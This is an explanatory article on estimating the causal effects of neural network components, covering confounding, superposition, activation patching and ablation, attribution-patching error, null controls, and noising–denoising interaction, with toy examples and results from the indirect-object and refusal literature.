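# Estimating the causal effects of a neural network's internal components when activations are confounded and features are superposed

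## Components, causal effects and confounding inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. These parts, called components, can be attention heads, layers, single neurons, or chosen directions in the space of internal values. The number or vector a component produces on a given input is its activation. Researchers can read an activation, overwrite it, and observe how the output changes. From such experiments they draw causal conclusions, for instance that a certain head makes a language model refuse harmful requests. They can judge whether these conclusions follow by using causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causes from correlations. Mechanistic interpretability also takes most of its vocabulary from causal inference.

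### The transformer as a causal graph

Large language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each token position, and adds to that vector layer by layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l .$$

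Here $z$ is the running vector, $a$ is the output of the attention layer, and $m$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The series of vectors $z$ is called the residual stream. The attention output is a sum over several heads. Each head takes in the vectors at position $t$ and earlier positions, and only heads can move information between positions. After the last layer, the model rescales $z$ and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, one score for each possible next token.

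The term $z_t^{l-1}$ on the right-hand side is the skip connection, which carries everything already in the stream past the layer unchanged. No single head or MLP is a bottleneck, because later layers also receive its input by a path that does not run through it. For a head, the other heads in its layer provide further paths, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

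This description already amounts to a causal model. In the formal version, a structural causal model has exogenous variables, which come from outside, and endogenous variables, which follow from the others by fixed functions. McGrath and colleagues match the two sides directly. The prompt is exogenous, the activations and logits are endogenous, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another wherever the first enters the computation of the second. In their phrase, "the compute graph is the causal graph". Chance enters only through the choice of prompt, since the prompt determines every activation. (They add that none of this implies that the network itself reasons about causes.)

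### Interventions and mediators

An intervention, written $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function that normally computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this deletes only the arrows into $Z$. Turning a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention. The needle no longer depends on the air pressure, but anything that depends on the needle still does. In a transformer, we can intervene on an attention head by overwriting its output during a run and letting the later layers compute as usual.

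A mediator is a variable on a path from a cause to its effect. The standard example comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework. A drug has a side effect, patients take aspirin for it, and the aspirin affects the disease, so part of the drug's effect on recovery is direct and part runs through the aspirin.

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the place of the aspirin. They were dissatisfied with probes, classifiers that try to read a property off the activations, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Their main example is the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 0.03 as the next word and "she" about 0.22, a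 ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1, and they define the total effect of the swap as the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes under "man". To measure the direct effect, they swap the word and hold the neuron at its value under "nurse".

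A few attention heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had far larger indirect effects than the rest on a set of pronoun-resolution sentences. A copy of the model with random weights showed almost no total effect on the profession prompts (0.117, against 112 for the trained model), so the bias came from training and not from the architecture. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces earlier experiments that forced neurons on and off to 2017 and 2018, and credits Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular. The survey treats every component as a potential mediator between input and output.

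### Confounders, estimands and identifiability

In the barometer example, low air pressure is the confounder. It causes both the needle's fall and the storm, so a falling needle predicts a storm very well, but turning the needle by hand doesn't cause one. Inside a network, a confounder is anything that affects a component's activation and also affects the output by a route that bypasses the component. The skip connection provides such a route for every component. All activations are computed from the same prompt, so common causes are plentiful too.

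A made-up network with one head shows the size the error can reach. Let $U$ be 1 when the prompt contains a harmful request and 0 otherwise. The head outputs $H = U$, and the score for refusing is

$$Y = 0.5\,H + 2\,U,$$

where the second term travels around the head. Across prompts, the refusal score is 2.5 higher when the head is active than when it is not. Overwriting $H$ with 1 instead of 0 on a fixed prompt raises the score by 0.5. Four fifths of the association has nothing to do with the head.

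Both numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities. In causal inference, researchers must therefore state the estimand, the exact quantity that a method is meant to measure. For example, the average height of all adults in Norway is an estimand, and the mean height of a thousand Norwegians is an estimate of it. The question "What does this head do?" doesn't specify an estimand, so a researcher could instead ask for the average change in refusal score over these prompts when the head outputs 0.

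An estimand is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which a magnet can tell apart but looking and weighing cannot. The same problem arises in the made-up network, where $H$ and $U$ always coincide in ordinary runs. The equation $Y = bH + cU$ therefore fits the observations for every pair of numbers with $b + c = 2.5$. The head's effect $b$ could be 0.5, 2.5 or negative, and running more prompts would not narrow it down. One pair of runs, with $H$ set by hand to 0 and then to 1, is enough to determine $b$.

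### Three rungs of evidence

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer questions on the next. Joshi and colleagues apply this distinction to refusal, with $h$ for the internal representation at some layer, $y$ for whether the model refuses and $x_0$ for one particular prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should have refused.

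| Rung | Question | Formal version | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Does $p(y \mid h)$ differ from $p(y)$? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Does $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ differ from $p(y)$? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
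| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, which activation would have led to refusal? | For which $\tilde h$ is $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ a refusal? | On this one run, the change would have caused refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

The made-up network sits between the top two rows. Its head is an excellent predictor of refusal and a weak cause of it.

Interpretability papers often seem to claim more than their methods support, though the exact rate is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues used language models to rate 186 claims from 50 papers, once for the method and once for the wording, and found the wording on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of cases. The figure falls to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrasing, such as "the circuit". Seven of the models agreed only moderately on the rung of the wording (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56,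 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the papers were not a random sample.

Their top rung, counterfactuals, is more contentious than it appears in the table. Joshi and colleagues place experiments that overwrite activations on the intervention rung. They argue that a counterfactual also requires inferring the background conditions of the particular run and holding them fixed, which requires a structural model. But on the account of McGrath and colleagues, the researcher already has that model, with every parameter, and the only background condition is the prompt. If so, running the same prompt again with one activation changed gives the exact counterfactual output, provided any random sampling of tokens stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request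 as harmful. To run that experiment, a researcher must first decide which activations amount to recognising harm, and the weights alone are not enough to determine that.

### Features, superposition and sparsity

The concepts a network represents are called features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They model each feature as a direction $W_i$ in activation space, so that features present with strengths $x_i$ produce the activation $\sum_i x_i W_i$.

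A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than $m$ features, so some of their directions must overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) restates for a toy network. The overlaps can be small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Networks can tolerate them when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) expresses sparsity as the probability $S$ that a feature is zero. On average, $n(1-S)$ of $n$ features are then active, or five of 100 when $S = 0.95$. In the introductory example of Elhage and colleagues, a network has two dimensions for five features. When the features are dense, it represents only the two most important. At 90% sparsity, it represents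 all five, arranged as a pentagon. Such exact statements are possible only in toy networks, where the experimenter chose the features, because the true features of a real language model are unknown.

### How confounding survives perfect control

An intervention deletes the arrows into a component, so no common cause can affect its activation. Medical researchers run expensive randomised trials to achieve this, but interpretability researchers can intervene directly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) observes that a network's low-level variables, unlike those of the weather, brains or economies, can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision. How, then, can confounding remain?

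It remains because control over activations is not yet control over the things people want to know about. There are four ways in.

Many studies choose components by scores computed from observed activations, without intervening. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores do not in general determine what an intervention would do. Prompt sets can contain properties that vary together. If every honest answer is also formal, an activation that tracks formality will also appear to track honesty. A single edit can change several features because their directions may overlap. The effect of changing one component can also depend on the state of the other components, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute to the bypass around that component.

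Only the observed scores and the co-varying prompt sets involve confounding in the strict sense, where a third variable drives both the supposed cause and the output. An edit that moves several features has a definite effect, but it is the combined effect of those features, and attributing it to just one of them is a mistake. If a component's effect depends on other components, that is interaction. The measured effect is correct for the state of the network in which the researcher measured it, but may be different in another state.

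The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Overwriting the activation removes the confounding in observed scores. It doesn't help when honesty and formality always vary together in the prompt set, which can only be fixed by using different prompts. Nor does it separate two features that share a direction, since even an exact edit along that direction changes both.

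## Measuring an effect by replacing an activation

Activation patching is the standard way to measure what one component does. The researcher replaces the component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and records how the output changes. Other names for the method include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

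### Three runs and a metric

The method needs two prompts that differ in the information of interest and in little else. In the example that *PatchLens* (2026) uses to explain patching to non-experts, one prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the other is "The Colosseum is in". The model continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves the activation of every component.
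2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one and records the new output.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the third run for every component and then repeats everything for many pairs of prompts. (The reverse experiment, with a corrupted activation in the clean run, can give a different number.)

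The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of short Python programs that follow this rule. Within a set they changed one or two details, such as "even" to "odd" in a comment, and made sure that the change took up the same number of tokens in all four models they studied. Matching lengths isn't always possible. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, has to handle answers of different lengths, so it copies activations only over the positions that both answers have.

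The researcher also has to choose an output metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$. They divide the effect of the patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

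A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The numbers in the following table are invented. Its last column gives the probability of "Paris" if "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Corrupted | 5 | 9 | −4 | 0.018 |
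| Patched at head A | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Patched at head B | 4 | 10 | −6 | 0.002 |

Head A scores $2/8 = 0.25$ and head B scores $-0.25$, so their effects on the logit difference are equal and opposite. But A raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.10, while B lowers it by less than 0.02 because it was already near zero. A researcher who looked only at probabilities could easily miss head B.

Zhang and Nanda saw this happen in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task in which the model has to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping names, they found only one of these heads using probability but both using the logit difference. The logit difference compares only two tokens, however,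 so it may not change when a patch makes the model answer "Madrid". Their third metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, covers this case because it compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run.

Each pair of prompts gives one score. The usual estimand is the average score over a population of pairs, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[s(x, x')]$, where $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. The mean score over the pairs in the experiment estimates $\mu$. If head A scored 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on four pairs, the estimate would be 0.25.

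### Choosing the replacement value

For many behaviours it is hard to construct a matching second prompt, so researchers instead ablate the component, replacing its activation with a fixed or uninformative value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare the candidate replacement values, measuring damage as the expected loss between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. In the table, $A(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$. The last column gives the damage from their own method as a share of the damage from each alternative, for the median component in their test on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task.

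| Replacement | Value | Question | Optimal damage as a share of this damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the component added nothing to the residual stream? | 11.1% |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | What if it always gave its average output? | 33.0% |
| Resampled | $A(X')$, with $X'$ a random prompt | What if it responded to some other prompt? | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, with $\pi(x)$ a matched prompt | What if only the relevant information were different? | 88.9% |
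| Optimal | $a^*$, the best constant | How well could the model do without this component's information? | 100% |

These questions can have very different answers. For example, a head might output $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the layers after it might use only the square of its output. The square is always 1, so the head passes no usable information to the rest of the model. Replacing its output with zero, which is also its mean, changes the square to 0 and may make the prediction much worse. A resampled value keeps the square at 1, so the prediction stays the same.

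Li and Janson describe the difference as deletion against spoofing. Any replacement that does not depend on the prompt deletes what the component knew about it. The new value may also insert false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive signals that contradict each other. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they choose the constant that does the least damage:

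$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better. To see this, write $g(a)$ for the expected loss with the constant $a$. If a method draws its replacement at random, its expected loss is an average of $g$ over the draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

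If the right estimand is the best performance possible without the component, as Li and Janson propose, then most of what zero, mean and resample ablation measured on the IOI task was spoofing. A researcher who wants to know how the model's answer depends on one fact in the prompt needs counterfactual replacement instead. On IOI, it ranks components similarly to Li and Janson's measure (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation). Li and Janson find the replacement value $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean, so the damage they report is an upper bound on the true minimum.

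### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component on each pair of prompts, so testing 1,000 heads on 500 pairs takes 500,000 patched runs. Attribution patching instead approximates the effects using backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. Each component's estimated effect is its gradient multiplied by the difference between the replacement and current activations.

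The estimate is the first term of a Taylor series. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the run held fixed, and let $\delta$ be the edit. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \;+\; \Phi(\delta).$$

The left-hand side is the exact patching effect. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $a$, and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps only $\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$, which is exact when the metric is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise, the gradient at $a$ may not accurately predict how the metric changes between $a$ and $a+\delta$.

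Estimating a patch's effect as the metric's slope times the change in activation can be very inaccurate when the metric saturates. Suppose the metric is $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Patching $a$ from 0 to 4 has a true effect of 0.98, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 4. Patching $a$ from 4 to 0 has a true effect of −0.98, but the slope at 4 is only 0.018, so the estimate is −0.07. A component with a large effect can therefore look irrelevant if the metric is nearly flat at the activation's original value.

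Earlier corrections for the error in attribution patching used the curvature of the patched component itself, such as that of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was between 2 and 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They therefore compute $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ for the full network and add it to the estimate. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ directly, so they don't need to compute the whole matrix $H$.

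With large edits, the corrected estimate can overshoot. In the example with $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$, the second-order term for the patch from 0 to 4 is −8, which changes the estimate from 4 to −4. To reduce this error, Zhang and Wang divide the edit into $K$ equal steps and correct each one at its own starting point, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$. In the example, five steps give 0.86, fairly close to the true effect of 0.98.

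They tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured error as the mean absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
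| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction often works very well on the IOI task, though it does overshoot on Pythia-410M. It does little on factual recall, where the error after five steps was still between 32% and 64% for all five models tested.

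Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, $\tilde R = |\delta^\top H\delta| \,/\, (2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|)$, which is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's score of 1.32 marked this estimate as unreliable, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. The score is less precise as a general test. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were off by that much.

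The practical case for the correction is weaker than its accuracy figures suggest. By Zhang and Wang's count, the one-step version takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, and the five-step version takes ten. Exact patching of the same head takes one forward pass. The score also contains the same second-order term that the one-step correction adds, so it's unclear how much computation the score can save. For a short list of suspicious heads, exact patching seems to take less computation and be more accurate.

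### Activations that no prompt produces

Even an exact patch can mislead, because the replacement value may come from a real run but its combination with the unpatched values may never occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, and take the activations $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Copying the first neuron's value from $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. With enough patches, the same happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes.

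A deviation $v$ from an activation $h$ may be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the layer's output stays the same. In a transformer, the skip connection also carries $v$ past that layer, so all the later layers would have to be insensitive to it as well.

Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case, a small circuit with three hidden units whose summed output is positive for class A and zero for class B. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. They add the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation, a common way of testing whether a direction encodes a concept. The output turns positive, as it should if the direction encodes the class. But for one of the two class-B activations, only the third unit is active after the change, so the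 experiment confirms the hypothesis through a unit that the network never uses on natural inputs. The circuit also shows a risk of mean ablation, because the average of its two class-A activations gives an output of zero, though each alone gives a positive output.

Such a change can also appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a context input to the circuit, the patched activation gives class A as long as that input is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it gives a third class, which natural activations never do in that range. They recommend repeating an intervention in several contexts, reporting how far the edited activations lie from natural ones, and checking for units that are active only after the edit. They also added a penalty on this distance when training an alignment method, which learns the directions to patch. On a synthetic task the distance fell from 0.032 to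 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, though they warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden routes.

Experiments on real language models give some evidence of the problem. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding large random noise to the vectors of its key tokens instead of swapping the tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, noise made a head in the first layer appear harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps, and the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They regard this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study, and they recommend swapping tokens.

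### Variation across prompts and settings

A component's effect also varies from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effects of edges, the connections between pairs of components, in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

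The average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely across prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is good enough for most purposes. But when researchers use the averages to build a circuit, a small subnetwork made of the highest-scoring edges, small changes in the data add or remove edges near the cut-off.

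Méloux and colleagues measured this by sampling the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, a procedure called the bootstrap, and searching for a circuit with each. They used a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. It averaged 0.790 for freshly generated datasets, so part of the instability may come from the bootstrap, which repeats some prompts and leaves out others. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

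The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of prompts. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completes a date with a later year, two configurations gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The configurations differed only in the replacement value and in whether the scores were combined by sum or median. The circuits shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is preferable by this measure of accuracy.

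An average can also hide that a component matters for only some prompts. A head's mean score is 0.25 if it scores about 0.25 on every prompt, but also if it scores 0.5 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a case from the IOI task. A feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, seemed important over the whole dataset but was involved only in sentences where the giver is the first person named. The note also describes a case of steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. The average response rose smoothly with the strength of the push, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the opposite way.

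The note recommends reporting the variance next to the mean. The variance would reveal a problem in both cases, but not which prompts are responsible. Searching for the responsible group afterwards is risky, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing a dataset will find one that seems to matter by chance. Dividing the prompts by sentence template is safer, since the researcher knows the templates before the experiment.

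### Null controls

A patching score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure gives when there is no effect to find. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used several controls in a study of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 arithmetic word problems. They saved the outputs of selected heads while the model reasoned step by step, and inserted them into runs where it answered directly. This moved the direct answers towards the answers the model gave after reasoning. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and randomly generated activations did not reproduce it. The different-problem control is stricter, because random values are unlike the network's normal activations and may fail for that reason alone.

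They then set the selected heads to zero. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 65.6% to 0%, but this drop is not decisive, because zeroing a random set of heads alone lowered accuracy to 37.5%. Zeroing heads chosen by their response to random activations lowered it to 12.5% or 28.1%, depending on the metric. Dura and colleagues point out that these heads are not a neutral baseline, since the selection favours heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. With 32 problems, 12.5% is four correct answers, so the difference from 0% is small.

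Another control is to run the same analysis on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result when they gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and fed it 300 film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy.

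They propose a statistical test in which the null hypothesis is a network of the same architecture with random weights, analysed by the same method. A standard way to run such a test is to compute the score $T$ on the trained network and scores $T_1, \dots, T_R$ on $R$ randomised copies. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \ge T\}}{R + 1},$$

so 99 copies can give a p-value as low as 0.01. For patching, $T$ should be the raw change in the metric. A random network barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, as Vig and colleagues found with their profession prompts, and a normalised score would divide by a number close to zero.

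When Méloux and colleagues applied their test to probes, it removed some false findings and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. They call the test a very low bar. Two incompatible accounts of a trained network can both beat its randomised copies, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

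## Why one component's effect depends on the others

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run can give a very different result from patching a corrupted activation into a clean run, and the gap between the two results can be larger than either one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this gap to the paths that bypass the component, which carry corrupted information in the first experiment and clean information in the second.

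### Four runs

Write $Y(x, A(x'))$ for the output metric when the model processes the clean prompt $x$ but the component has its activation from the corrupted prompt $x'$. Two prompts and two activations give four possible runs:

| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $x$ | $A(x)$ | $Y(x)$ |
| Noising | $x$ | $A(x')$ | $Y(x, A(x'))$ |
| Denoising | $x'$ | $A(x)$ | $Y(x', A(x))$ |
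| Corrupted | $x'$ | $A(x')$ | $Y(x')$ |

The noising effect, or natural indirect effect (NIE), is what the model loses when the component alone is corrupted. The denoising effect, or pure indirect effect (PIE), is what the model gains when the component alone is restored:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, A(x')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(x', A(x)) - Y(x').$$

The interaction (INT) is the difference between them:

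$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, A(x')) - Y(x', A(x)) + Y(x').$$

The identity $\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$ holds exactly in any network. A positive INT means the component contributes more when the rest of the network has the clean input, and a negative INT means it contributes less. The names can be confusing because Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here.

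It seems better to treat NIE and PIE as effects of the same component in two different states of the network than to regard PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do. Their reason is that the bypass keeps its corrupted values throughout, but the noising experiment also holds the bypass fixed, at its clean values. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" would turn NIE into −PIE and PIE into −NIE, and would leave INT unchanged.

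Interaction is a different problem from confounding. The made-up network with $Y = 0.5H + 2U$ has confounding but no interaction, because overwriting the head changes the score by 0.5 on every prompt. If the score were $Y = HU$ instead, overwriting the head would change it by 1 on harmful prompts and by 0 on all others. Both are correct causal effects of the head, with no confounder left to adjust for, but neither is its effect on every prompt.

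### Interaction as curvature

The later layers receive the sum of the component's and its bypass's contributions to the residual stream. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the metric as a function of the residual stream $z$, and let $z'$ be the value of $z$ in the corrupted run. Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the component's contribution by $\delta_A$ and the bypass's by $\delta_B$. The four runs evaluate $\Psi$ at $z'$, $z' + \delta_A$, $z' + \delta_B$ and $z' + \delta_A + \delta_B$, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

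PIE is the change in $\Psi$ along one side of the parallelogram, and NIE is the change along the opposite side. They can differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_A$ changes on the way across. Second derivatives measure how slopes change, and integrating them over the parallelogram gives

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_A^\top \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ averaged over the parallelogram. INT is therefore zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if $\Psi$ is affine (a linear function plus a constant), because an affine function has the same slope everywhere.

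For example, let the stream be a single number and let $\Psi(z) = 1 - e^{-z}$, the saturating metric from the discussion of attribution patching. Suppose the component and the bypass each add 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric is 0.982 in the clean run, 0.865 in both patched runs and 0 in the corrupted run. PIE is then 0.865, NIE is 0.117 and INT is −0.748. Either contribution alone brings the metric most of the way to its clean value, so restoring one in the corrupted run raises the metric a lot, while removing one from the clean run lowers it only a little.

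The formula also implies that INT should be small when the two prompts are similar, because $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are then small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by mean NIE and by mean PIE, then compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when the order is the same. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

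| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object (IOI) | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object (IOI) | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 on the indirect-object task with new names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. When the correlation is this low, the choice between noising and denoising largely determines which heads seem important. Vig and colleagues had assumed no interaction, and found similar NIE and PIE values on their pronoun sentences. Their corruption only replaced "she" with "he", so the assumption probably did little harm there, but that is no reason to expect it to hold for other prompts.

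Interaction is also rare in Tracr, one of the field's standard benchmarks. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the true circuit and can check whether a method finds it. Different variables of a program occupy perpendicular parts of the residual stream, and an operation takes in only the ones it uses. The effects of a component and its bypass therefore add up, unless some operation combines the component's output with another changing variable, for instance by comparing two counts. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above $10^{-5}$ for any component and pair of inputs. Recovering the circuits of these programs therefore doesn't test whether a method can handle interaction, one of the main difficulties of real language models.

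### The indirect-object circuit

The indirect-object task is the best-studied case. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for the task made up of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. In the example where John gives a book to Mary, duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" occurs twice and where. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three name movers then copy "Mary" to the output, while two negative name movers make "Mary" less likely. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues selected for their effect after ablating the three name movers.

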